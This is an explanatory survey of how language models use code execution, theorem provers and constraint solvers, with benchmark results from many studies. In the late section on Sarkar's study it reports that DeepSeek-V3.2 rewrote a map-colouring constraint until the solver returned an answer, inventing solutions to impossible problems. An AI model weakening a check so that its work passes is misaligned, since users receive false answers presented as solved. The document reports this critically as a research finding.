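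Real language models aren't linear rules either, so Tong and colleagues tested the idea on them. They had models translate programs back into prose, then added either this text or an ordinary chain of thought to the question. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two, but it was lower with the translated programs. In the main test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 39.0% of the time with the question alone, 52.0% with the translated program and 56.5% with the ordinary chain of thought. When Tong and colleagues varied the number of examples in the translation prompt, accuracy with the translated program was always lower, by 5.7 to 13.3 points, so either the programs or the translations lost something useful.

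### Do stronger models gain as much?

The six models were small or already old in 2026, and they had to answer in a single response with a fixed format. Tong and colleagues ran a smaller test on 350 problems with two stronger models. GPT-5.4 scored 42.6% in prose, 41.4% with simulated code and 54.0% with executed code. The pattern is the same as before, but execution added about 13 points instead of 31.

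Claude Opus 4.6's results don't settle much about whether writing the program or running it helped more, because each method was scored on a different number of problems. Opus solved 174 of 330 problems in prose (52.7%), 116 of 158 with simulated code (73.4%) and 107 of 138 with executed code (77.5%). The remaining responses were presumably excluded because software couldn't read them. The percentages alone would suggest that writing the program helped far more than running it. But if the missing responses count as wrong, prose did best, and if they don't, the methods may have been scored on problems of different difficulty.

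The same issue affects Grok Code Fast 1, a model specialized in programming. It scored 47.7% both in prose and with simulated code, and 56.0% with executed code. The 56.0% covers only 284 of the 350 problems and falls to 45.4% if the rest count as wrong.

The choice of tasks also favors execution, because every problem has one correct answer that an algorithm can produce and software can verify. Tong and colleagues caution that the result may not hold for vague or open-ended questions.

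### A program stays short when the problem grows

Even a model that never makes a mistake can run out of tokens while simulating a program. If the coin question asks about 5,000 cents instead of 50, only a few digits in the program change, but the number of additions rises from 163 to 19,963. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025) formalizes this observation as a theorem about token budgets. Its experiments usually capped responses at 16,384 tokens, less than one token per addition in the 5,000-cent case.

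The theorem relies on three definitions. The length of a response is the total number of tokens in the prompt, the model's text, and the input and output of any tool. Two responses use the same strategy if they solve the problem with the same core algorithm. A strategy is feasible under a budget of B tokens if the model has a nonzero probability of writing a response that uses it and has a length of at most B.

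For any budget, the theorem holds, there is a problem size at which a model with a tool has feasible strategies that the same model lacks without one. The proof has two steps. A model with a tool can always choose not to use it, so it loses no strategies. And for an algorithm whose simulation in text grows with the size of the problem, some size will push the simulation over the budget while the program still fits. (As worded, the theorem picks one problem size for all budgets. That can't be right, since a large enough budget fits any given simulation, and the proof picks the size after the budget.)

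This result applies only to particular strategies for solving a problem. A model that adds the numbers from 1 to n one by one will exceed any budget as n grows, but it can also use the formula n(n + 1)/2, which takes one line. The prompt also counts toward the budget. Lin and Xu give the example of solving a large system of equations with one line of Python, but if the prompt has to list all the coefficients, a large enough system will exceed the budget with or without a tool. The budget doesn't include computing time, so a short program that would run for a thousand years counts as feasible.

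The theorem also doesn't establish that a model will find the strategy. It requires only a nonzero probability of writing the right program, and a model that does so once in a billion attempts meets that requirement. Experiments are needed to measure how often a model finds a useful program.

Lin and Xu trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to use Python on competition problems. They then measured how often at least one of k attempts was correct. If Python only made the model more reliable, a model without Python should catch up given enough attempts.

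| Problems | Text, 1 attempt (%) | Python, 1 attempt (%) | Text, 256 attempts (%) | Python, 256 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3 | 78.3 | 90.0 | 96.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 51.8 | 68.4 | 86.7 | 96.7 |
| Omni-MATH-512 | 35.9 | 51.3 | 68.4 | 82.0 |

The text-only model didn't catch up with the model that had Python on any of the three sets. (AIME is a US school competition.) On Omni-MATH-512, a selection of 512 very hard problems, 15.4% of the problems were solved only by the model with Python and 1.8% only by the model without it.

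This comparison also changes both the tool and the training. The model with Python had extra training, while the text-only baseline in this test appears to be the original Qwen3-8B. Lin and Xu also trained a text-only version but don't report its results over 256 attempts. They cite earlier work in which such training improved a model's first attempt without widening the range of problems it could solve. That makes the tool the more likely explanation for the gain, but it doesn't rule out the training.

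One of their examples uses a strategy that would be impractical in prose. The problem concerns polygons inside a circle, with m sides of one length and n sides of another, and asks how many pairs (m, n) up to 100 are possible. The model first reduced the geometry to an equation with no simple solution, then wrote a program that tested all 10,000 pairs and counted 940 as possible. The program looks for a change of sign between preset points, so it could miss solutions if the function crosses zero twice between two neighboring points.

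Using a tool more often doesn't necessarily lead to more correct answers. Lin and Xu also trained versions of the model to call Python earlier. On AIME 2025, the first call came about 1,000 tokens into the response on average, down from about 4,000, and calls per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3, but accuracy stayed about the same.

### Tool calls that don't change the answer

*With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was asked what material a glove in a photograph was made of. The model wrote Python code that loaded the photograph and displayed it again, without enlarging or cropping it, and then answered. A model without tools answered correctly on its first try.

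Guo and colleagues studied two open models, DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, that answer questions about images and can write Python to edit the image or calculate. They ran each model normally and again with a prompt that forbade code. They also trained a third model without tool use, on data from the same pool as DeepEyesV2's. Of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, 93.2% were also solved by DeepEyesV2 with code forbidden, by the third model, or by both. The equivalent figure for Thyme was 96.0%.

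Those percentages slightly favor the alternatives, because two models get a chance to match one. But the results are similar when each model is compared only with itself. On questions where DeepEyesV2 called a tool, the tool version corrected 9.3% of the answers and spoiled 9.4%. For Thyme, the figures were 4.5% and 4.0%. In Tong and colleagues' experiment, execution corrected 33% and spoiled less than 2%.

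The effect of tools differed between benchmarks, which the averages don't show. On ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, DeepEyesV2 scored 88.1% with tools and 83.3% without them. On WeMath, a set of mathematical problems with images, it scored 37.8% with tools and 43.1% without. It also wrote more with tools, averaging 445 tokens per question compared with 413 without them.

Like Tong and colleagues, Guo and colleagues separated the code from its result. They deleted either the code or the tool's output from finished responses, then had the model answer from the edited text. On ChartQA, DeepEyesV2 normally scored 88.1%. It scored 87.1% with only the code and 80.2% with only the output, so the output contributed little. Thyme stayed within about a point of its normal score in both cases. The edited responses are unlike anything the models were trained on, which may explain part of DeepEyesV2's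 drop.

These results don't contradict the three-method experiment. Tong and colleagues chose problems that take many exact steps, and they ran a program for every one. Many of Guo and colleagues' questions require the model to read an image, and the models chose when to write code, often for questions they could already answer. On mathematical problems, where a calculation might have helped, DeepEyesV2 was wrong both with and without tools in 37.1% of the cases where it called a tool.

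### A frontier model with and without Python

More capable models can gain from tools on questions about images. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, which came out in June, reports results with and without Python. On ChartMuseum, another set of questions about charts, Mythos 5 scored 85.9% without Python and 93.2% with it, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Capabilities*. Python therefore cut the share of wrong answers by about half. (The summary labels the scores "with/without tools," but it also describes the model's main improvement as being without tools, which fits only if the lower score comes first.)

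The advantage was larger for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had described in a system card two months earlier. That model scored 80.7% without Python and 92.2% with it, a gap of 11.5 points. The gap fell to 7.3 points for the newer model, mostly because that model did better without Python. On FigQA, which uses figures from biology papers, the gap shrank from 6.9 points to 1.8.

Python does more than arithmetic in these tests. *Section 6*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview card, lists image-processing libraries and a cropping tool alongside code execution. If Mythos 5 had the same tools, it could enlarge a small chart label and read it, gaining new visual information. The two ChartMuseum scores aren't enough to separate the effects of seeing more detail, calculating exactly, and writing code. Isolating the effect of writing code would require a run in which Mythos 5 writes the same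 code but never sees the output.

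## Logic questions translated for theorem provers

Deciding whether a conclusion follows from a text may require no arithmetic. In 2023, three research groups published systems, called Logic-LM, SatLM and LINC, that translate the text into logical formulas for a theorem prover or another solver. The systems often did better than a chain of thought, but their results depended heavily on the translation.

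### Formulas and proof by refutation

Most of this work uses first-order logic, which describes things with predicates, meaning properties or relations. For example, `Signed(ana)` means that Ana signed. The quantifiers are ∀x ("for every x") and ∃x ("there is an x"). The other symbols are ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then). Premises entail a conclusion if the conclusion is true in every situation where all the premises are.

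Take this question: "Every committee member who voted yes signed the letter. Ana did not sign. Did Ana vote yes?" A direct translation is:

```text
Premise 1:  ∀x ((Member(x) ∧ VotedYes(x)) → Signed(x))
Premise 2:  ¬Signed(ana)
Question:   VotedYes(ana)
```

Most people would answer no, but a prover that gets only these formulas answers "unknown." Provers usually work by refutation, as Z3 did with the confidentiality agreements. To prove that Ana did not vote yes, the prover assumes that she did and looks for a contradiction:

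```text
1.  VotedYes(ana)                       assumption
2.  ¬(Member(ana) ∧ VotedYes(ana))      from premises 1 and 2
3.  ¬Member(ana)                        from lines 1 and 2
```

Line 3 would be a contradiction if Ana were known to be a member, but the translation doesn't include that fact. Assuming that she did not vote yes leads to no contradiction either, so the formulas do not determine whether she did. If Ana is a member, she did not vote yes, but if she is an outsider, she may or may not have.

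If someone adds `Member(ana)`, it contradicts line 3, and the prover concludes that Ana did not vote yes. The rule that only members vote yes, `∀x (VotedYes(x) → Member(x))`, would work too. A reader supplies one of these facts from context without noticing. In a quiz, "unknown" would be marked wrong, but someone auditing the vote might want to know that the conclusion rests on an unstated assumption.

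"Unknown" can also mean that the prover ran out of time. No program can settle every question in first-order logic, so provers run with a time limit.

### Logic-LM: four solvers and repair from error messages

*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) matches each type of problem with a solver. A language model translates the problem into the solver's language, using a description of that language and a few examples. Either fixed rules or a model then turn the solver's result into an answer. If the formulas don't run, the system uses chain-of-thought reasoning instead.

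These are the results with GPT-4, without repair of faulty formulas:

| Dataset | Questions | Solver | Formulas that ran (%) | Chain of thought (%) | Logic-LM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProntoQA | Generated deductions about fictional things | Pyke | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.2 |
| ProofWriter | Generated facts and rules | Pyke | 99.0 | 68.1 | 79.7 |
| LogicalDeduction | Putting objects in order | python-constraint | 100.0 | 75.3 | 87.6 |
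| FOLIO | Deductions written by experts | Prover9 | 79.9 | 70.6 | 78.9 |
| AR-LSAT | Law school admission test | Z3 | 32.6 | 35.1 | 43.0 |

Logic-LM beat chain-of-thought prompting on four of the five datasets and raised average accuracy from 69.6% to 74.5%. On the fifth, ProntoQA, chain-of-thought prompting did much better, even though all of Logic-LM's translations ran.

Only 32.6% of the AR-LSAT translations ran, and 60.0% of those gave the right answer, which accounts for about 20 of the 43 points in the AR-LSAT score. The other 23 must have come from the chain-of-thought fallback.

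When a solver returns an error message, Logic-LM can send it back to the model with the faulty formulas and prompt it for a correction. This raised the share of GPT-4's translations that the solver could run from 79.9% to 85.8% on FOLIO and from 32.6% to 39.8% on AR-LSAT. Among the translations that ran, accuracy fell slightly on both datasets. Pan and colleagues point out that the error messages help the model write valid formulas, but a valid formula can still misrepresent the problem.

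In one such case, GPT-4 confused "above" with "below" and wrote the constraint `Dan > Eve`. In another, it wrote `WildTurkey(eastern)` instead of creating a predicate for eastern wild turkeys. That formula was acceptable by itself but didn't connect with the other formulas.

Another of their examples has nearly the same structure as the Ana question. In it, Karen binge-watches every popular Netflix show and downloads everything she binge-watches, and she has not downloaded *Black Mirror*. GPT-4's formulas led to the correct conclusion that *Black Mirror* is not popular. The puzzle states outright that *Black Mirror* is a Netflix show, and without that sentence the answer would have been "unknown."

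### LINC: ten translations and a vote

*LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) used a single prover, Prover9, but had the model translate each problem ten times. Prover9 returns "true," "false" or "uncertain" for each translation. The system discards translations with syntax errors and takes the most common verdict among the rest. This is self-consistency applied to translations, so it can correct an occasional slip but not an omission that most of the ten share.

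On 360 ProofWriter problems, GPT-4 scored 98.3% with LINC, 26 points more than with a chain of thought, and GPT-3.5 scored 96.4% with LINC. With a chain of thought, GPT-3.5 did no better than guessing once a proof needed more than one step, while its accuracy with LINC stayed near perfect at every proof depth up to five.

FOLIO's language is more natural, and GPT-4 scored 72.5% on it with LINC and 75.3% with a chain of thought, a difference that was not statistically significant. The two methods made different errors, however. When LINC answered "true" or "false," it was right 93% of the time, compared with 81% for the chain of thought. But it found only 60% of the answers that really were "true" or "false," compared with 75% for the chain of thought. LINC answered "uncertain" more often because its translations tended to leave out information and rarely added anything false.

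Olausson and colleagues describe two ways in which translation loses information. In one example, the prover was given "When a person reads a book, that person gains knowledge" and "Harry read the book *Walden*," but could not conclude that Harry gained knowledge because the unstated fact that Harry is a person was missing from the formulas. In the other, the model turned a description of Heinrich Schmidt into the single predicate `NaziGermanPolitician`, so the prover could not derive that he was German, even though the text included that fact.

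Chains of thought failed for other reasons. GPT-4 concluded, for example, that Mike must have an F1 visa because he needs a work permit that F1 students need, although other students might need one too. In another chain, it found no evidence that platypuses are reptiles, then labeled that claim false instead of uncertain.

The two methods were both right on 108 of the 182 FOLIO problems and both wrong on 21, of which 16 turned out to be ambiguous or badly specified. Only one method was right on the other 53. The methods therefore agreed on at most 129 answers. Agreement between them is better evidence than either answer alone, though a user has to run both.

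Olausson and colleagues also had models write the formulas and then answer without a prover. The models did no better than when they answered without formulas. Similarly, Tong and colleagues later found that programs hardly helped unless Python ran them.

### SatLM: constraints instead of a plan

A Python program must do its calculations in a workable order, so the model has to plan the solution before writing the program. *SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) leaves that planning to the theorem prover Z3. Suppose x + y = 3, x − y = 1, and the question asks for x − 2. To write a Python program, the model has to rearrange the equations to find x. With SatLM, it copies both equations and adds `x - 2` as the quantity to find. Z3 works out that x = 2 and y = 1, so the answer is 0.

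Ye and colleagues call this declarative prompting, because the model states what must be true and not how to find it. With Codex and one answer per question, it helped most on problems that didn't suggest an order of calculation:

| Dataset | Chain of thought (%) | Python program (%) | SatLM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 62.7 | 72.7 | 71.8 |
| GSM8K problems with systems of equations | 46.5 | 43.4 | 69.4 |
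| Algebra textbook problems | 53.6 | 52.3 | 77.5 |
| CLUTRR (family relationships) | 40.8 | 58.9 | 68.3 |
| ProofWriter | 80.1 | 83.7 | 99.7 |
| Law school admission test | 23.5 | – | 35.0 |

SatLM measured how much Z3 contributed by having the model write the constraints and then solve them in prose. Accuracy on the systems of equations was 54.5%, between the results for chain of thought and the full method. Writing constraints thus helped even without a solver, unlike writing formulas in LINC's test. This is probably because SatLM's model reasoned through the constraints step by step, while LINC's answered immediately after writing the formulas. When SatLM's model also had to answer immediately, it scored only 26.6%.

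Z3 can also show that something is wrong with a translation that runs. SatLM gives no answer if Z3 reports that the constraints conflict, or if more than one answer fits and the system labels the problem ambiguous. On the systems of equations, SatLM answered 90.0% of the questions and was right on 77.1% of those, while Python programs answered 95.8% and were right on 45.2% of those. SatLM still returned a wrong answer without any warning on about a fifth of all the questions.

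Codex sometimes added missing facts while translating. In one problem it took "animals" to mean the chickens and cows together, and in another it added that red is a primary color. A model could add Ana's membership in the same way, but the solver would also accept a false addition.

### Errors that a solver reports and errors that stay silent

The table below uses the Ana question to show the main types of translation error. Each translation includes `Member(ana)` unless the error is leaving it out, so the correct verdict on "Ana voted yes" is "false." Arity is the number of things a predicate applies to.

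| Error | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Premise 1 lacks a closing parenthesis | Error message |
| Wrong arity | `Signed(x, letter)` in premise 1 but `Signed(ana)` in premise 2 | Error message |
| Lost implicit fact | `Member(ana)` is missing | "Unknown" |
| Mismatched predicates | `Signed(x)` in premise 1 but `SignedLetter(ana)` in premise 2 | "Unknown" |
| Reversed implication | `∀x (Signed(x) → (Member(x) ∧ VotedYes(x)))` | "Unknown" |
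| Wrong connective | `∀x (Member(x) ∧ VotedYes(x) ∧ Signed(x))` | The premises conflict, so any conclusion follows |
| Dropped condition | `∀x (VotedYes(x) → Signed(x))` | "False," as expected |

Only syntax and arity errors reliably produce an error message. *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning* (Thatikonda, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists other errors that stop a prover, including unsupported symbols and using one name for both a thing and a predicate, as in `Platypus(platypus)`.

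They count a missing quantifier as a syntax error, but *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) includes a dropped ∀ among the mistakes that can lead to a wrong verdict from Vampire, another prover. It also gives the example of `like` and `likes`, which a prover treats as unrelated predicates.

A wrong connective can be especially harmful because it can make the premises contradict each other. The version in the table means that everything is a committee member who voted yes and signed, which contradicts the premise that Ana didn't sign. A prover can then prove both that Ana voted yes and that she didn't, and a system that stops at the first proof will report whichever it tried first. Checking whether the premises can all be true together, as SatLM does, catches this error.

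Whether "unknown" reveals an error depends on the question. An arithmetic problem should have one answer, so finding several suggests a mistake. In FOLIO, "uncertain" is one of the three permitted answers, so a fact missing from the translation can produce the same result as a question that really is open. Vishwanadha, Ghosal and Aditya (2025), in *LOGICPO*, consider accuracy on "uncertain" questions highly unreliable for this reason. In one of their examples, a model wrote `SAT2016` for a version of the SAT exam that it called `SAT` elsewhere, and the prover could not connect the two.

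A dropped condition is even harder to notice when the answer is correct. Vishwanadha and colleagues read 117 translations from GPT-3.5 and two versions of a small model, Phi-3.5 Mini, all of which had led to the correct answer "true." In 13 of them, the model had replaced an "either … or" that allows only one option with a plain "or," which allows both. The error did not affect those answers but could change the answer to another question about the same text.

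This also matters for training. Vishwanadha and colleagues trained models on translations that had produced the right verdict, though they acknowledge that such translations may still be wrong. Of their 16,962 examples, 52% had the answer "uncertain," compared with 33% of the original FOLIO problems. Translations that reached "uncertain" by accident may explain part of the increase.

People make many of the same mistakes. The error categories in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* draw on an earlier analysis of 604,000 incorrect translations by students, who confused connectives, added or dropped negations and swapped arguments. When several statements are translated together, the translator can also invent a premise, omit one or make two conflict. The checklist for errors of meaning in *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) also covers the order of quantifiers and any numbers in the text. The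 checker must quote the relevant sentence word for word before judging a formula.

Better models make fewer of the errors that a solver reports. *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (Xu, Beckmann et al., 2025) found that invalid formulas were the most common failure for the open models tested, including DeepSeek-V3.1. GPT-4o rarely wrote invalid formulas, and most of its failures were errors of meaning.

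### From templated sentences to natural text

ProntoQA and ProofWriter consist of generated sentences such as "If something is big then it visits the rabbit," which are already close to formulas. FOLIO and the law school test use more varied language and leave more unsaid. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Hypothesis to Premises*, had two models translate problems for solvers and used the share of correct answers as a measure of translation accuracy:

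| Dataset | GPT-4 (%) | DeepSeek-V3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LogicalDeduction | 96.0 | 89.6 |
| ProntoQA | 90.5 | 87.8 |
| ProofWriter | 83.4 | 82.1 |
| FOLIO | 73.8 | 72.5 |
| AR-LSAT | 43.0 | 40.4 |

GPT-4's AR-LSAT score matches, to two decimal places, the one Pan and colleagues reported in 2023, which counted chain-of-thought answers. If this score also counts them, the share of correct translations was lower than the score.

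Training small models on translations widened the accuracy gap between generated and natural text. Thatikonda and colleagues trained four models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on formulas for ProofWriter's generated text and FOLIO's natural text. Phi-4-mini's accuracy rose from 68.7% to 97.8% on ProofWriter but only from 28.1% to 38.9% on FOLIO. The training data may explain some of this, since they generated formulas for 15,000 ProofWriter problems and had far fewer for FOLIO.

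Generated text can also be hard. The four models, none of which had trained on ProntoQA, scored between 21.6% and 51.6% on it. Its invented words, such as "jumpus," seem to have made it harder for them to pick the right predicates.

### Measuring whether predicates match

A model can avoid some mismatches by listing its predicates before it writes any formulas. Thatikonda and colleagues measure how well the list and the formulas agree:

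```text
coverage = predicates in both the list and the formulas / predicates in the formulas
usage    = predicates in both the list and the formulas / predicates in the list
```

Suppose a model lists `Member`, `VotedYes`, `Signed` and `Letter` for the Ana question, then uses `Member`, `VotedYes` and `SignedLetter`. Two predicates appear in both places, so coverage is 2/3 and usage is 2/4.

Models normally wrote the list and the formulas in one response. Thatikonda and colleagues instead stopped the model after the list, then gave the list back and asked for the formulas. On ProverQA, a dataset the models had not trained on, this raised Phi-4-mini's coverage from 46% to 62% and its accuracy from 24.4% to 31.0%. On FOLIO, coverage rose from 86% to 92%, but accuracy stayed at 38.9%.

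Higher coverage may not mean a better translation, because neither measure involves the original text. A translation of the Ana question that omits `Member(ana)` can score 100% on both.

### Choosing a formal language for each question

The same problem can be easy to express in one formal language and awkward in another. In *Adaptive Selection of Symbolic Languages for Improving LLM Logical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 translate three datasets into three languages: rules for Pyke, first-order logic for Prover9 and constraints for Z3. They then let GPT-4 choose the language for each question from a description of each language's strengths.

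| Dataset | Rules (%) | First-order logic (%) | Constraints (%) | Model's choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProntoQA | 93.6 | 98.8 | 80.6 | 99.8 |
| ProofWriter | 78.8 | 95.5 | 63.8 | 96.0 |
| LogicalDeduction | 36.3 | 42.0 | 90.0 | 91.3 |

An ordering puzzle takes only a few constraints, such as `blue_book > yellow_book`. In first-order logic, the model also has to spell out facts about positions that a reader takes for granted, for example that two books can't share one. Most of the lost accuracy on LogicalDeduction came from formulas that didn't run. Only 32.0% of the first-order translations ran, but 88.8% of those gave the right answer. That makes 28% of all questions, and random guesses on the rest brought the reported accuracy to 42.0%.

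On a mixture of 300 problems from the three datasets, letting the model choose the language scored 96.0%, compared with 79.7% for using first-order logic on every problem. Across the table above, the model's choices average 95.7%, while using the best single language for each dataset would average 94.8%. So nearly all the benefit comes from recognizing the type of puzzle, which is fairly easy with datasets this distinct.

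Xu and colleagues tried a similar method on five datasets, including one that matches patients with clinical trials. GPT-4o chose the expected solver 98.0% of the time and got 92.1% of the answers right. When the solvers were chosen at random, it got 29.0% right. On FOLIO, however, the solver method scored 69.1%, while GPT-4o scored 76.0% when it answered directly and was told only the type of reasoning required.

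### Translating only the clear parts

Li and colleagues propose leaving sentences that are hard to translate in prose. Their method has the model translate sentences with an explicit logical structure, such as "if" or "or." The model then compares each formula with its sentence, and the method discards the formula if there is any doubt that they match. With GPT-4, an average of 15.7% of the text stayed in prose. The share was larger where translation was harder, rising from 2.7% for LogicalDeduction to 21.2% for FOLIO and 37.0% for AR-LSAT.

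A solver can't use a mixture of formulas and prose, so in this method the model also does the deduction. It assumes the conclusion and works backward to see whether the premises support it. With GPT-4, the method scored 84.2% on FOLIO, about 10 points more than a version of Logic-LM. When the model did the deduction in all cases, translating selectively scored on average 4.7 points higher than translating everything and 7.2 points higher than translating nothing. But because a solver no longer checks the deduction, a reader has to trust the model's reasoning or follow it step by step.

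### When the translation is worth the trouble

With a full translation, anyone can rerun the prover on the saved formulas, inspect the proof and add or remove a premise to see what changes. In the Ana example, this shows which assumption the answer needs. LINC's 93% accuracy on "true" and "false" answers also suggests that, at least for GPT-4 on FOLIO, these answers deserve more trust when they come from a prover than from a chain of thought.

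However, the model has to settle everything the text leaves open before the prover starts. A person reasoning in prose can ignore irrelevant sentences and supply background facts when needed, but a translator has to choose the predicates in advance and use them consistently. Each additional premise is another chance to make a mistake. The prover guarantees that the deduction is valid, but newer models increasingly manage deduction without help. Li and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, scored 99.6% on ProntoQA with a chain of thought and 84.2% with the solver method.

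*When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025) concludes that solvers help only when a problem states nearly everything needed to solve it but has many possibilities to try. GPT-4o did better without a solver on short deductions. On difficult Zebra puzzles, where clues determine who lives in which house, CodeLlama-13B, a much weaker model, beat GPT-4o when CodeLlama was given a solver and an example of how to write the constraints.

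More recent work trains models to use a solver while they reason. In *SAT-RL*, Sun and Meel (2026) first train a model on examples of solver use. They then give it generated problems with known solutions, let it call a solver such as Z3 over several turns, and reward it for solving them. They report large improvements on familiar and unfamiliar types of logic problem.

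## Scheduling and assignment problems given to constraint solvers

Solving a constraint problem means assigning a value to each of several variables without breaking any of the stated restrictions. In a staff roster, for example, the variables are shifts, the values are workers, and the restrictions cover leave and maximum hours. Seating plans, exam timetables and Zebra puzzles have the same form. In an optimization problem, the solution must also be the best by some measure, such as the lowest cost.

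### Why backtracking suits a solver

A solver usually searches by backtracking. It picks a value for one variable, works out which values this rules out for the others, and moves on to the next variable. If a variable has no values left, the solver undoes an earlier choice and tries another. A Zebra puzzle with four houses and four features has 24⁴ = 331,776 possible arrangements, and one with six of each has about 10¹⁷. A solver can discard most of these in large groups.

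Software keeps an exact record of its choices, while a language model reasoning in prose has to keep that record in its text. He and Wang observed that models tend to string deductions together instead of trying a value and going back if it fails. Models make similar errors on *HyperLogic*, the set of Chinese logic problems. For each of seven frontier models answering without tools, 50% to 64% of the errors were missing or extra cases, and only 12% to 26% were misread rules. If models read rules better than they keep track of possibilities, it makes sense for them to write the rules for a solver and let it do the search.

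### Answer Set Programming and minimal cores

*What Is Answer Set Programming?* (Lifschitz, 2008) describes Answer Set Programming (ASP) as declarative programming for difficult search problems. A program contains facts, rules that generate candidate solutions, and integrity constraints that rule out some of them. A solver such as clingo then searches for a candidate that satisfies every constraint.

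ASP can also express rules with exceptions, such as "birds fly unless they are penguins." *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (Ishay and Lee, 2026) compared ASP with an SMT solver on questions about such rules. Five models averaged 92.9% accuracy with ASP and 35.8% with the SMT solver, where guessing would give 33.3%. On large grid puzzles, the models did better with the SMT solver (72.2% against 56.2%), probably because their training data included more code for it.

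Sarkar (2026), in *From Errors to Proofs*, had models write every decision in one fixed form, `assign(Variable, Value)`, with exactly one value for each variable. The same software can then check a roster, a seating plan or a colored map. A run has four possible outcomes:

- clingo returns an assignment.
- clingo reports a syntax error and points to the faulty rule.
- The program has a solution, but it contains no assignments, usually because the model forgot the rule that generates them.
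- The program has no solution.

A solver's error message helps the model correct a faulty rule, as in Logic-LM, but a result of "no solution" doesn't show whether the problem is impossible or the model added a constraint that isn't in the text.

To narrow down why no solution exists, Sarkar's software computes a minimal unsatisfiable core, a set of constraints that cannot all hold together but could if any one were removed. It uses deletion filtering, removing one constraint at a time and running clingo again. If there is still no solution, the constraint stays out. Otherwise, it goes back in. The constraints left after the software has tried removing each one form a minimal core.

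Suppose Mia and Tom can each work at most one shift, Tom can't work nights, and a manager needs someone on the morning, evening and night shifts. A model might write:

```text
shift(morning). shift(evening). shift(night).
1 { assign(S,mia); assign(S,tom); assign(S,nobody) } 1 :- shift(S).

:- assign(morning, nobody).
:- assign(evening, nobody).
:- assign(night, nobody).
:- #count { S : assign(S,mia) } > 1.
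:- #count { S : assign(S,tom) } > 1.
:- assign(night, tom).
```

The second line gives each shift to Mia, Tom or nobody. Each line that begins with `:-` forbids what follows it. Two people can't fill three shifts at one shift each, so clingo finds no solution.

Without the first constraint, nobody has to work the morning, so Tom can take the evening and Mia the night. That constraint goes back in, as do the ones for the other two shifts. Without Mia's limit, she can work the morning and night while Tom works the evening, and without Tom's limit, he can work the morning and evening while Mia works the night. Both limits go back in too. Letting Tom work nights doesn't resolve the conflict, so that constraint stays out. The other five form the core, and dropping any one of them removes the conflict.

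Suppose instead that the text had called the night shift optional. The model would then have added the constraint `:- assign(night, nobody)` without any basis in the text, making a solvable problem impossible. The core would be the same, because the software computes it from the program alone, but it would now contain an invented constraint. The model can compare the five constraints with the text, delete the wrong one and run clingo again. Mia and Tom can then cover the morning and evening.

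In Sarkar's system, the prompt lists the unsatisfiable core, a set of constraints that cannot all be met together. The model can then correct a constraint that misstates the problem, or leave the program unchanged if the problem is impossible. The system allows up to three rounds of repair.

A core is less informative if the model writes general rules. If one rule requires a worker for every shift and another limits each worker's shifts, the core would contain only those two rules and wouldn't identify the night shift. The solver also produces a core only when the constraints conflict. If the model omits Tom's limit, clingo returns a roster in which he works twice, and nothing prompts a repair.

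### Seventy-seven problems

Sarkar generated 77 problems of seven kinds, 14 of them impossible, and tested Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model:

| Method | Correct, of 77 | Correct (%) | Invented solutions, of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 57 | 74.0 | 3 |
| Chain of thought | 76 | 98.7 | 0 |
| Solver, no repair | 65 | 84.4 | 0 |
| Solver, repair from error messages | 68 | 88.3 | 0 |
| Solver, repair from cores | 69 | 89.6 | 0 |

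Chain of thought failed only on a map-coloring problem with 90 regions, which the solver route got right. The solver route made no mistakes on six of the seven kinds of problem, but of the 12 scheduling problems it solved none without repair and four with repair using cores. Scheduling required the model to write constraints on counts, such as the number of people working each day. Sarkar notes that a different prompt, or an example of counting, might have helped.

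Unsatisfiable cores did help with one roster of six workers and five days. The core contained the last day's staffing requirement and the six workers' limits. From this, the model identified that it had encoded a higher staffing requirement than the text specified. It relaxed the requirement and got a valid roster.

Cores made a much larger difference for DeepSeek-V3.2, which Sarkar treats as the weaker model. Given only the result that clingo had found no solution, it invented solutions to 11 of the 14 impossible problems (79%). With cores, it invented one (7%). In one problem, four regions all border each other and only three colors are available. Given only the result that there was no solution, the model weakened the rule that neighbors must have different colors until clingo returned a map with two neighbors in the same color. When the feedback identified that rule as the source of the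 conflict, the model kept it and correctly reported that no coloring exists.

Sarkar concludes that models never invent a solution when they use a solver, but this was true only of Gemma. DeepSeek invented no solutions when it answered directly, but it did when it used a solver with poor feedback, which made it far less reliable. A solver can't prevent invented solutions if the model can rewrite the constraints until they can be satisfied.

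The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the core, because only the prompt with the core includes a warning that the problem may be impossible. That warning alone might have prevented many of the inventions.

The study is also very small. On Gemma, repair from cores beat repair from error messages by one problem. Three inventions in 14 problems are compatible with a true rate from about 8% to 48%. The problem texts came from templates, and the models received a list of the variables and their permitted values, so translation was easier than it would be for a manager's email.

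### Where the solver route gains and loses

Experiments by He and Wang show how much the type of problem matters, though the models they used are now old. They tested GPT-4o and CodeLlama-13B on 1,000 Zebra puzzles, three sets of arithmetic problems, and 300 problems from EntailmentBank, which asks for conclusions from everyday scientific facts. The models answered in prose or wrote programs in Python or Prolog, a language for facts and rules. If a program had a syntax error, the model could try again up to ten times.

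On the Zebra puzzles, GPT-4o scored 28.2% reasoning in prose and 38.1% with Python. When the prompt included an example that turned each sentence into a line of code, it scored 71.7%. On EntailmentBank, where problems need little search but rely on unstated background knowledge, it scored 81.8% in prose and 27.4% with Prolog. Prose also did better on ordinary word problems (94.6% against 87.7% with Python).

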